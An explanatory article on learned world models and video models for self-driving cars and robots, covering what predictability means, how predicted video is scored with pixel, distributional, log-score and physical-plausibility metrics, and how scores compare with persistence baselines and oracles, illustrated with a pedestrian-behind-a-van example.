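# Predictability of learned world models and video models: how it is measured and whether it matters for safety

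## What is a learned world model, and what does it mean to call one predictable?

A learned world model is a computer model that predicts what a camera or other sensor will record next. It learns to do this from recorded data, mostly video, rather than from equations of motion written by an engineer. It usually also takes as input the action a machine is about to perform. For example, given the last second of footage from a car's front camera and the command to brake, a driving world model generates the footage that should follow. Developers of self-driving cars and of robots that handle objects are particularly interested in these models because testing an action in reality costs money and can hurt someone.

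*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts its history of the idea in 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds and testing actions on those models before acting. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber rebuilt this design with modern neural networks and showed that a controller could learn its task entirely inside the model's simulation.

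The term has since spread to game-playing systems, robot simulators and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, and the Shanghai team finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The team defines it very broadly, as a compression, within finite computing resources, of how the physical world changes from state to state. Work on machines that act needs a narrower definition, in which a world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or internal states, usually given the actions to be taken.

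The last clause separates world models from video models in general. A video model generates or predicts frames, and can learn to from any footage, even without a record of actions such as steering or braking. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that such a model averages over whatever behaviour its training clips contained. It can continue a clip, but its output does not show what difference braking would make. A video model serves as a world model once its forecasts respond to actions.

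### From one frame to a rollout

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define a world model as three functions applied in turn: an encoder, a function for the dynamics (the predictor) and a decoder. Suppose that the front camera of a moving car records a frame, $x_t$, with a van parked at the kerb ahead. The frame consists of hundreds of thousands of pixel values or more. The encoder $E$ compresses it into a latent, $z_t$, which is a much shorter list of numbers. The predictor $P$ takes that latent and the action $a_t$, say a certain pressure on the brake, and computes the latent for the next moment. The decoder $D$ expands the result into a picture:

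$$z_t = E(x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(\hat{z}_{t+1})$$

The hats mark forecasts. If the model works, the predicted picture shows the van a little larger than before, and the increase is smaller with hard braking than with no braking. During training, the developers compare the forecasts with what the camera recorded and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error.

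A single frame shows where the van is but not how fast anything is moving. Many encoders therefore take in the previous latent and the previous action along with the new frame, so the latent also summarizes what came before. Zhu cautions that even then, a latent is not the true state of the street. The encoder computes it from what the sensors recorded, so a street with a person behind the van and one without get the same latent if the footage is the same.

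The predictor looks further ahead by running on its own output. It computes $\hat{z}_{t+2}$ from $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and the next action, then $\hat{z}_{t+3}$ from $\hat{z}_{t+2}$ and the action after that, with no new camera frames after the start. This process is called a rollout, and the length of time it covers is the horizon. At ten frames a second, a three-second horizon takes thirty passes through the predictor, and the errors from each pass carry into the later ones. The robot models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) run this way. The model receives one frame of the scene and a list of actions and generates a latent for every step. The decoder turns each latent into a frame, using the starting frame as a reference.

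Some predictors return a single next latent, while others return a probability distribution from which a user can sample several different rollouts with the same starting frame.

### Pixels or latents

Most video world models use all three parts. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce the frames they receive, supplies the latents. The predictor forecasts future latents, and the decoder turns those forecasts into video. A few world models, as Scardecchia and Yang note, predict pixels directly. Another family has no decoder, and its encoder and predictor learn together to forecast only latents. One example is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022.

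The case for dropping the pixels is that a machine seldom needs them to act. A car must track the van but not the reflections in its windows, and a model that forecasts only latents can leave the reflections out. The drawback is that nobody can watch the forecast. Scardecchia and Yang cite several groups that later trained decoders on such latents and found that background texture was missing in some cases and the orientation of the robot's hand was missing in long rollouts in another. LeCun regards pixel reconstruction as a waste of capacity. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but it values reconstruction because it shows what a latent has failed to keep.

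The difference affects how a model can be tested. A tester can compare a predicted frame with the frame the camera later records, but can compare a predicted latent only with another latent from the same encoder. If that encoder leaves out pedestrians, the comparison will not reveal the omission.

### What autonomous systems use them for

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of risks and defences, covers models that developers use for learning, planning, simulation or safety assessment. For a car or a robot, that means choosing actions, warning of danger while the machine runs, and simulating tests.

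A planner chooses an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of the candidates. In the version Zhu describes, the planner rolls out many possible action sequences from the current latent and picks the one whose final latent is closest to the latent of a desired goal. The machine executes only the first action of that sequence, then takes a new camera frame and plans again, which limits the harm a bad long-range forecast can do. Developers can also train a controller inside the world model and install only the controller, so the model doesn't have to run on board.

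A warning system lets another component choose actions and steps in when the forecast looks bad. Peper and colleagues give the example of a car that switches from its neural controller to a simpler safety controller if the world model predicts a collision. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses camera images to compute the warning as a probability that the system will stay safe. A system can also use forecasts to check the world model itself. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the system compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the actual frame when it arrives, and the safety filter becomes more cautious as the gap widens.

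In simulation, the world model generates the surroundings in which another system is tested. Waymo, the robotaxi company, describes such a model in *The Waymo World Model* (2026). It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars also use. One demonstration starts with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images in which Waymo's driving software evades the vehicle. Robot developers run similar tests on a smaller scale. Scardecchia and Yang give a world model's predicted video of a robot to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot completed its task.

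### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose now that the van at the kerb is tall enough to hide a person. When a car approaches, one time in ten a pedestrian steps out from behind the van into the car's path; otherwise nothing happens. Until the pedestrian appears, the camera has recorded nothing that distinguishes this approach from the other nine.

Something similar happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The speeds and the report that the injuries were minor come from Waymo. The company also said that its technology detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge",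 in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school*. That street offered more clues than the invented one, because it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The van scene leaves such clues out so that a single number, one in ten, sums up everything that can be inferred about the future from the past.

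Different uses require different predictions about this van. A planner or a warning system needs the probability that somebody will step out. A test engineer can make a pedestrian appear on every run, but needs the model to show realistically what happens next.

### One word for five properties

The literature uses "predictability" for five different properties. In driving, for example, the word can describe the street, the world model's forecasts, its latents, its failures or the car.

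Scene predictability is how far the past determines the future, regardless of the model. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) defines it as the upper limit on correct forecasts from past observations under the best possible strategy. In the van example, a forecaster who has to name one outcome does best by always naming "nobody", and is right nine times in ten. A larger network or longer training cannot raise that figure because the missing information is not in the footage, although a camera mounted somewhere else might supply it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), which reports experiments on cooking-inspired robot tasks, uses the term "prediction gap" for such cases, in which the sensors can register a failure but give no reliable sign of it beforehand. The limit also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. *Long-term Traffic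 Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the movements of road users branch into several plausible futures as the horizon grows. In the van example, the very next frame is close to certain, but a few seconds later there may or may not be someone in the street.

Forecast accuracy is how close a particular model's forecasts come to what happens. Some authors also call this predictability. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026), a paper on electricity supply, distinguishes the "intrinsic" predictability of the data from the "realized" predictability of the model, and gives a good reason for doing so: a large error does not by itself show whether the model is poor or the series is hard to predict. Given the same footage of the street, a model that puts the pedestrian's chance at one in ten has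 used all the information available, while a model that puts it at zero has not.

Latent predictability is how well the next latent can be computed from the present latent and the action. An encoder that registers pedestrians makes the next latent hard to predict at the van, because the latent changes abruptly one time in ten. Leaving pedestrians out makes prediction easy. Zhu gives the limiting case of an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input, which makes the next latent perfectly predictable but useless for any decision. The title of Scardecchia and Yang's paper refers to predictability in this sense, and they want latents to be informative as well because predictable latents can be useless.

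Failure predictability is how well one can tell beforehand where a model or system will succeed or fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with six hypothetical driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but whose failures depend on bends and fog in patterns that are simpler for some systems than for others. The glossary in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes this property from reliability, because a failure can itself be predictable. A model that misses pedestrians only at dusk may miss as many as one that misses them at random, but users of the first model know when to distrust it.

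Behavioural predictability is how well people nearby, such as pedestrians, can foresee what a vehicle or robot will do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that road users must be able to anticipate the vehicle's behaviour from its motion, its signals and the scene before they have to commit to a response. Roboticists often distinguish predictability from legibility. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), a motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it reveals the goal quickly and clearly. The two can conflict, since a car that swings out much earlier than necessary to pass a van makes its intention clear early but departs from the path people expect. Shinde and colleagues use "predictability" for both because, they argue, a road user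 must first infer what the vehicle intends and then judge whether its motion fits.

A system can be predictable in one of these senses without being predictable in another. A model that outputs the same picture of an empty street for every input is perfectly repeatable, but it is wrong whenever the street is not empty. A model may forecast almost every approach correctly and then fail without warning. At the van, where there is a one in ten chance that somebody will step out, even the best possible forecaster cannot tell on which approach it will happen. A car that brakes because of an excellent forecast may baffle the driver behind, who sees a clear road, while people nearby can easily predict a delivery robot that has no world model and rolls along the pavement at a constant walking pace.

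## How is the accuracy of a predicted video measured?

Researchers usually test a forecast by hiding the last few seconds of a recorded clip from the model, having it predict them, and comparing the prediction with the recording. They may compare pixels, the outputs of another neural network, the paths of road users, or whole collections of videos. These comparisons can rank the same models in different orders, even in a scene as simple as the one with the parked van.

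### Comparing a frame with the recording

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE). Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, write it for an image of $L \times W$ pixels as

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{LW}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\left(\hat{x}^{(i,j)} - x^{(i,j)}\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the recorded frame and $\hat{x}$ the predicted one. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same error on a decibel scale:

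$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $M$ is the largest value a pixel can take. A higher PSNR is better, and a tenfold fall in MSE adds 10 decibels.

Both scores weight every pixel equally, so the background dominates. In a frame of 512 by 320 pixels, the size at which *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) compares its models, a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 0.6% of the area. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if the model leaves the pedestrian out and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.3, the MSE rises by about 0.0005. Making the whole frame too bright by 0.03, which a viewer would barely notice, raises the MSE by 0.0009.

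Mao and colleagues object to whole-image averages because a car that shifts by a few pixels may be about to collide, yet the shift barely changes the average. They instead use a segmentation model to outline each object in the predicted and real frames, then measure the distance between the centres of the two outlines. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a standard world model got the position wrong by 3.8 pixels ten steps ahead while the pole was upright, and by 11.9 pixels thirty steps ahead when it was falling, on a scale 96 pixels wide. An engineer can interpret those figures directly, but the measure needs the object to be in both frames. Mao and colleagues leave invented objects and missing ones, such as a pedestrian the model failed to foresee, to later work.

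The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_{\hat{x}}\mu_x + C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the means and variances of the pixel values in the two images, $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is their covariance, and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominator away from zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM penalizes a slight change in brightness less than MSE does, but it still summarizes the whole image and gives the pedestrian no special weight.

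Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both frames through a network trained to recognize objects and compares the network's internal activations:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \phi_l(\hat{x})_{hw}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $\phi_l$ is the normalized activations of layer $l$, which form a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ come from experiments in which people judged which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. A lower LPIPS is better. Small differences in texture that would raise MSE have little effect on LPIPS, but LPIPS reflects what people notice in pictures, which may not be what a driver needs to know.

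All four scores evaluate each frame separately. Zidan and colleagues point out that they therefore don't measure consistency over time. A video in which a van jitters one pixel left and right from frame to frame can get the same score as one in which the van stays one pixel out of place in the same direction.

### One pixel behind the van

Suppose a model has to predict a single pixel in the gap beyond the van. The pixel is 1 if the pedestrian appears, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. Consider three models. The first always predicts a grey of 0.1. The second always predicts 0, meaning no pedestrian. The third generates one definite future each time, and the pedestrian appears in one in ten of these futures, matching the true rate.

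The grey forecast is off by 0.9 one time in ten and by 0.1 the rest of the time, so its expected MSE is $0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. The "nobody" forecast is off by 1 one time in ten, so its expected MSE is 0.10. The third model is off by 1 when it shows a pedestrian and nobody comes ($0.1 \times 0.9$) or shows nobody and a pedestrian comes ($0.9 \times 0.1$), so its expected MSE is 0.18. The model with the right distribution of futures therefore has the highest expected error, twice that of the grey forecast.

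The reason is general. If $Y$ is the outcome and $X$ the forecast, and the forecast has no information beyond the probabilities, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-X)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(X) + \left(\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[X]\right)^2$$

The first term, 0.09, comes from the scene, and no model can remove it. The second term raises a model's error when its forecasts vary, even when the variation is correct. A model trained to minimize MSE therefore learns to predict the average of the possible futures. In a full video, that average is a blur with a faint, transparent pedestrian, which is not one of the possible futures. A low error can also be weak evidence of a good model, since predicting "nobody" comes within 0.01 of the best possible score and requires no knowledge of pedestrians.

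The log score avoids the problem by grading the stated probability. It charges a model $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what then happened. A forecast of 0.1 costs on average

$$-(0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.9\ln 0.9) \approx 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

A forecast of 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.325 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). No other probability does better on average, and a forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.693. The flat "nobody" forecast gives zero probability to an event that happens one time in ten, so its average penalty is infinite. The log score thus separates the two models that MSE rated almost equal. It gives the sampling model the same score as the grey forecast read as a probability, because the sampling model's probabilities are right.

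The log score is hard to apply to whole videos. Many video generators produce samples but not their probabilities, and the probability of a whole video depends on millions of pixels, most of them background. Researchers who want a log score usually apply it to simpler quantities, such as vehicle speeds.

### Predicted paths and the best of several guesses

Where the forecast is a path, the standard scores are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE). With predicted positions $\hat{p}_t$ and true positions $p_t$ over $T$ steps,

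$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert$$

Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are in metres and ignore direction. If a car's true position is right at a van's bumper, a forecast that puts it half a metre short gets the same score as one that puts it half a metre inside the van. *HanoiWorld* (2026) says that such averages can miss rare, dangerous cases. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the averaged versions of ADE and FDE as unrelated to safety.

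A single path is also an unfair test when several are plausible. Many researchers therefore let the model draw $K$ samples and count only the closest one:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\text{ADE}^{(k)}$$

This removes the penalty for showing futures that did not happen, but it also removes any penalty for showing them too often. On the one-pixel street, the model that samples at the true rate misses a real pedestrian only if all its samples are empty. With ten samples, its expected error falls from 0.18 to 0.035. A model that shows a pedestrian in half its samples, five times too often, gets an even lower expected error of about 0.001, because ten samples almost always include both outcomes. Yet a car that relied on this second model would brake hard for pedestrians who weren't there. Best-of-$K$ scores favor models whose samples cover every possible outcome, even when their probabilities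 are wrong.

### Comparing collections of videos

Fréchet distances give up on matching a forecast to its own recording. Researchers collect many real images and many generated ones, run all of them through a trained network, and summarize each collection by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's outputs. The distance between the real collection ($r$) and the generated one ($g$) is

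$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) applies this to single images, using an image-recognition network called Inception. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies it to clips, using a network trained on video, so it can measure motion. Lower scores are better for both.

FVD can give a good score to videos that are realistic but wrong for their scenes, because the formula doesn't link each generated video to the scene it was meant to continue. Shuffling a model's forecasts, so that each street received the future of some other street, would leave the FVD exactly the same. Suppose someone always steps out on school streets in the test set and never on others. A model that reversed this pattern could generate the right proportion of pedestrians, all on the wrong streets, and still score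 well.

With the pixel as the only feature, the distance reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The table lists it with the other scores for the one-pixel street, and lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | Expected MSE | Best of 10 | Fréchet distance | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
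| Always "nobody" (0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | infinite |
| Samples, pedestrian 1 time in 10 | 0.18 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Samples, pedestrian 1 time in 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.693 |

The four models rank in a different order in each column, so reporting only one of these scores favors one kind of model, perhaps unintentionally.

Baraldi and colleagues cite evidence that FVD favours the quality of individual frames over realistic motion, although later work has reduced this bias by computing the features with a different network. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports JEDi, a newer measure of the distance between video collections, alongside FID and FVD.

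According to *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark of vehicle dynamics, researchers at first judged driving world models mainly by FID and FVD, and by how well perception or planning software performed with their output. Newer benchmarks combine several kinds of score. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes one, DrivingGen, which adds measures of image quality, consistency over time and agreement with the intended path, as well as a Fréchet distance computed on paths. *WorldLens* (2025) tests whether the video follows the commanded action, a test that world models especially need. A plausible-looking video does not show that the model has captured the effects of actions, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*.

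### Testing motion against the limits of a real car

None of these scores asks whether the predicted events are physically possible. For vehicles, engineers can check this directly, because tyres and steering set known limits. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, propose a protocol with five layers for models that generate traffic situations for testing. Four layers examine the model's internal states. The fifth takes each generated path, computes accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and applies three limits:

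- the combined acceleration must stay within the grip of tyres on dry asphalt, $\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2}/g \leq 0.8$;
- sideways acceleration must not exceed 3 m/s²;
- sideways jerk must not exceed 5 m/s³.

The results also include pass rates for forward acceleration and sideways speed. The Physical Validity Rate is the share of paths that pass. Real drivers also break some of these limits, particularly those set for comfort, so Mammen and colleagues subtract the rate for the training recordings from the rate for the generated paths. A difference near zero means the generated paths stay within the limits about as often as the recorded ones.

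They tried the protocol on a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder from which users can sample new outputs, trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German highways. For five of the six types of manoeuvre, the validity of the generated paths was within about five percentage points of that of the real ones. When a car crossed several lanes to the left in one movement, validity fell from 84.3% for real paths to 74.5% for generated ones. Jerk was the main cause, since 98.3% of the real paths kept within the limit but only 76.6% of the generated ones did. Mammen and colleagues suspect that there were too few training examples and that small errors in velocity become large errors in jerk. The ordinary reconstruction error was also highest for this manoeuvre, which was some sign of a problem, but it could not show that nearly a quarter of the generated paths were too abrupt.

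A second comparison used both the validity rate and a log score based on a Waymo benchmark, which measures how closely the distributions of generated speeds, accelerations, jerks and sideways displacements match the real ones. The VAE came first of four models on both measures, but the order below it differed. A generative adversarial network had a better log score than a simple recurrent model (7.7 against 9.5, lower being better), but its validity rate was 85.6 points below that of the real data, compared with 64.9 points below for the recurrent model. A set of paths can therefore match real traffic better overall even though more of its individual paths are impossible to drive. The comparison does not show which designs are best, because the three weaker models were deliberately minimal demonstrations and the recurrent one takes no actions as input.

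The protocol works on paths, which must first be extracted from video. According to *VehDyn*, DrivingGen recovers the camera's motion from the generated footage and measures how smooth its velocity and acceleration are. Errors in the recovered motion would affect jerk most, for the reason Mammen and colleagues give.

### Lists of faults

A car's path is only part of the scene. Baraldi and colleagues, who reviewed world models for driving and robotics, generated videos with existing models and sorted the faults they saw under five criteria:

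- visual quality, which a misshapen truck violates;
- temporal consistency, which fails when a car suddenly appears from behind a truck;
- traffic adherence, as when a truck crosses under a signal that changes in an impossible order;
- physical conformity, which rules out traffic lights that float in the air;
- condition consistency, meaning that the video does what the user asked.

For models that output control commands, the list includes collisions and, for robots, whether the gripper takes hold of the object properly.

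Six video generators then received scores from 1 to 4, where 4 meant realistic. Their averages ranged from 2.3 for Vista, a driving model, to 2.7 for MagicDriveDiT. Five of the six scored lowest on temporal consistency, at 1.8 to 2.2, and Vista scored equally low on obeying traffic rules, at 1.9. The ranking means little because the models differ in how many frames they generate and how much guidance they receive, and both affect the score. In robot control, the model Octo moved the correct object in 47.9% of familiar tasks but placed it on the target in only 16%. With newly worded instructions, it never got the object to the target.

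Other AI models graded the videos, and Baraldi and colleagues acknowledge that human annotation remains more reliable. The second criterion is also hard to apply to the van scene. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van appears abruptly, like the faulty car, so the grader has to work out whether the object was hidden or came from nowhere. A simple measure of smoothness would penalize a correct forecast of the pedestrian.

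### Current scores for physical plausibility

The newest general benchmarks replace impressions with measurements where they can. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, run specialized vision models over generated videos to extract quantities such as depth, position and velocity, and check these against physical laws. They tested six video generators, each with text alone and with text plus a starting image. The second set-up is closer to that of a world model, which also starts from a frame. Its scores out of 100 were:

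| Model | Follows the prompt | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials | Motion and persistence | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 96.8 | 67.7 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 29.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 92.8 | 62.5 | 48.9 | 34.2 | 50.7 | 20.1 |
| LingBot-Video | 80.2 | 58.1 | 50.8 | 33.4 | 60.7 | 26.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 88.6 | 66.6 | 45.8 | 31.1 | 52.6 | 23.6 |
| Wan2.1 | 84.6 | 59.2 | 40.9 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
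| SANA-Video 2.0 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 21.3 | 48.0 | 19.5 |

Mechanics and conservation, which covers forces, collisions, momentum and energy, was the weakest area for every model. Scores in this area were just as low with text alone, ranging from 18.7 to 30.0. A starting image did not reliably help. It raised MiniMax H3's visual quality by 7.1 points but lowered its mechanics score by 5.2. Most models did worse on a harder set of scenes that included robots, hidden objects, clutter or a moving camera.

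The columns are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues manually set the thresholds that turn measurements into marks, and most of the checks have no reference measurement from a real scene. A score of 29 in mechanics is therefore not necessarily half as good as a score of 58 in visual quality. The measurements' agreement with human ratings is firmer evidence. On the physical criteria, the rank correlation between the two was 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. A general-purpose multimodal language model judging the same criteria reached only 0.14 and gave the top mark 73.7% of the time. That casts some doubt on the physical scores in Baraldi and colleagues' review, because a model of this type produced them.

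*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) instead had 459 people rate eight generators from 1 to 5 on 13 physical laws. Google's Veo 3.1 and the larger Wan2.2 model tied for the best overall score, 3.28. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos, which NVIDIA develops as a world model, scored 2.91. Lin and colleagues also used the ratings to train an automatic judge. Its overall bias was 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the weakness of AI graders may come from how they are trained.

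WorldBench compares generated videos with physics simulations. Zidan and colleagues report that leading video world models score only 45% on its measure of how much the predicted outlines of objects overlap with the correct ones.

These benchmarks handle uncertainty about the future in different ways. Lin and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, Physics-IQ, for assuming that each scene has one true continuation. The same assumption made the best model lose in the one-pixel street example. They instead write the outcome into the prompt. For example, they add to "a ball rolls across a table" that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Annotators then know what to look for, and the generator has to depict the fall correctly but does not have to predict it. This is enough for a test engineer, but a planner needs to know how probable an outcome is, which a plausibility score does not measure.

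## How much of the score is prediction, and how much could any model predict?

A forecast score means little without two reference points, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a forecast that takes no skill, usually the persistence baseline, which assumes that the future will look like the present. The ceiling is the score of the best forecast anyone could make from the same past observations. A model that scores slightly above the floor may have learned almost nothing or nearly everything it could, depending on how close the ceiling is to the floor.

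### Copying the present

Copying the last input frame is hard to beat on video because most of a scene barely changes in a fraction of a second. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) compared several networks on UCF101, a set of clips of people doing sports and other activities. Copying scored a PSNR of 30.0 decibels for the next frame, and the best network scored 29.6. For the frame after that, the network was slightly ahead, by 26.0 to 25.8. Copying also beat the network in *Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction* (2017) on UCF101, because clips with very little motion raised copying's average score.

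For moving objects, a stronger baseline is to predict that they will keep moving in the same way. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found that predicting each pedestrian would keep the same speed and direction could outperform the best neural networks of the time.

The skill score expresses a model's error relative to such a baseline:

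$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A skill of 1 means no error, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means the baseline was better. *ThinkJEPA* (2026) compares latent forecasts of a robot pushing objects with a copy of the last latent, and describes the copy as a lower bound. A trained predictor can do worse than the copy, so the copy is a lower bound only in the sense of a minimum standard.

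A simple process shows how to read the score. Let $x$ be a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the driver corrects a tenth of the distance, and a random push moves the car again:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

Nobody can forecast the push, so the best forecast for $h$ steps ahead is $0.9^h x_t$. The squared error of this forecast is $1 - 0.9^{2h}$ times the variance of $x$, and that of persistence is $2(1 - 0.9^h)$ times the variance.

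| Steps ahead | Best possible error | Persistence error | Skill of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.33 |

A skill of 0.04 is close to the best attainable at one step but would be poor at ten. The best attainable skill rises with the horizon, even though the forecasts get much worse, because copying gets worse even faster.

Persistence also becomes too easy to beat in long forecasts. Always forecasting the centre of the lane gives an error of 1, and persistence does worse than that from the seventh step onwards. A model with an error of 1.10 at ten steps has a skill of 0.16, about half of what is possible, but it is still less accurate than assuming that the car is in the centre. Long forecasts therefore need to be compared with the long-run average as well as with persistence.

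At the parked van, the persistence forecast is "nobody", and its expected squared error is 0.10. The lowest possible expected error is 0.09, so no model can have a skill above 0.10 there.

Some researchers also report a ceiling. In semantic forecasting, a model predicts which pixels of a future frame will belong to roads, cars, people and other classes, and the score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions. *Dense Semantic Forecasting in Video by Joint Regression of Features* (2021) gives these figures for Cityscapes, a collection of street videos. The forecast horizons come from *Single Level Feature-to-Feature Forecasting with Deformable Convolutions* (2019).

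| Forecast | 0.18 seconds ahead | 0.54 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last segmentation | 53.3% | 39.1% |
| Best model | 69.6% | 57.9% |
| "Oracle" | 75.8% | 75.8% |

The model closed 72% of the gap between copying and the oracle at the shorter horizon and 51% at the longer one. But the oracle is the same segmentation network applied to the real future frame, so on the van street it would mark a pedestrian who had just stepped out. No forecaster could do that reliably, which means the best achievable score is below the oracle's by an unknown amount.

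These scores also depend on how well a network interprets a single frame. A better segmentation network raised the oracle's score by 3.3 points and the forecasts' scores by 1.8 and 0.9 points. Some of the difference between two world models' scores may likewise come from their encoders, even if neither model predicts better.

### What the predictor adds

*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) separates the two with a multiple-choice test. A model receives a short first-person clip of housework and must pick the clip that came next from eleven candidates, so random guessing is right 9.1% of the time. All eleven come from the same video, so recognizing the kitchen does not help. The model's predictor forecasts the latents of the next one to four seconds, and the model's answer is the candidate whose latents are closest to that forecast, using the same distance measure that its developers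 minimized in training.

Each predictor's contribution is measured against a control that uses no predictor. The control chooses the candidate whose latents are most similar to those of the opening clip. Both answer the same 27,000 questions, drawn from 704 videos. If they use the same encoder and distance, any difference in accuracy is due to the predictor.

| Model | Full model | Control without predictor | Predictor's contribution |
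|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-g | 0.736 | 0.444 | +0.291 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 0.437 | 0.396 | +0.041 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | 0.424 | 0.396 | +0.028 |
| LeWM | 0.201 | 0.208 | −0.007 |
| DINO-WM | 0.136 | 0.315 | −0.179 |

The V-JEPA models are Meta's joint-embedding predictive architectures for video, and the ViT labels give the size of the encoder. V-JEPA 2 is right more than four times as often as chance, but the control does almost as well, so this is weak evidence of prediction. V-JEPA 2.1 has a slightly better encoder, which adds 0.048 to the score, and a far more useful predictor. Its predictor contributes between 0.281 and 0.302 (95% interval), compared with 0.021 to 0.036 for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. The control for ViT-H uses the smaller ViT-L encoder, so part of the 0.041 for ViT-H may come from its larger encoder.

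The average for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L also obscures a difference between clip lengths. On one-second clips, the predictor lowered the score from 0.500 for the control to 0.452 for the full model. On four-second clips, it raised the score from 0.258 to 0.361. V-JEPA 2.1's predictor added between 0.27 and 0.31 at every clip length.

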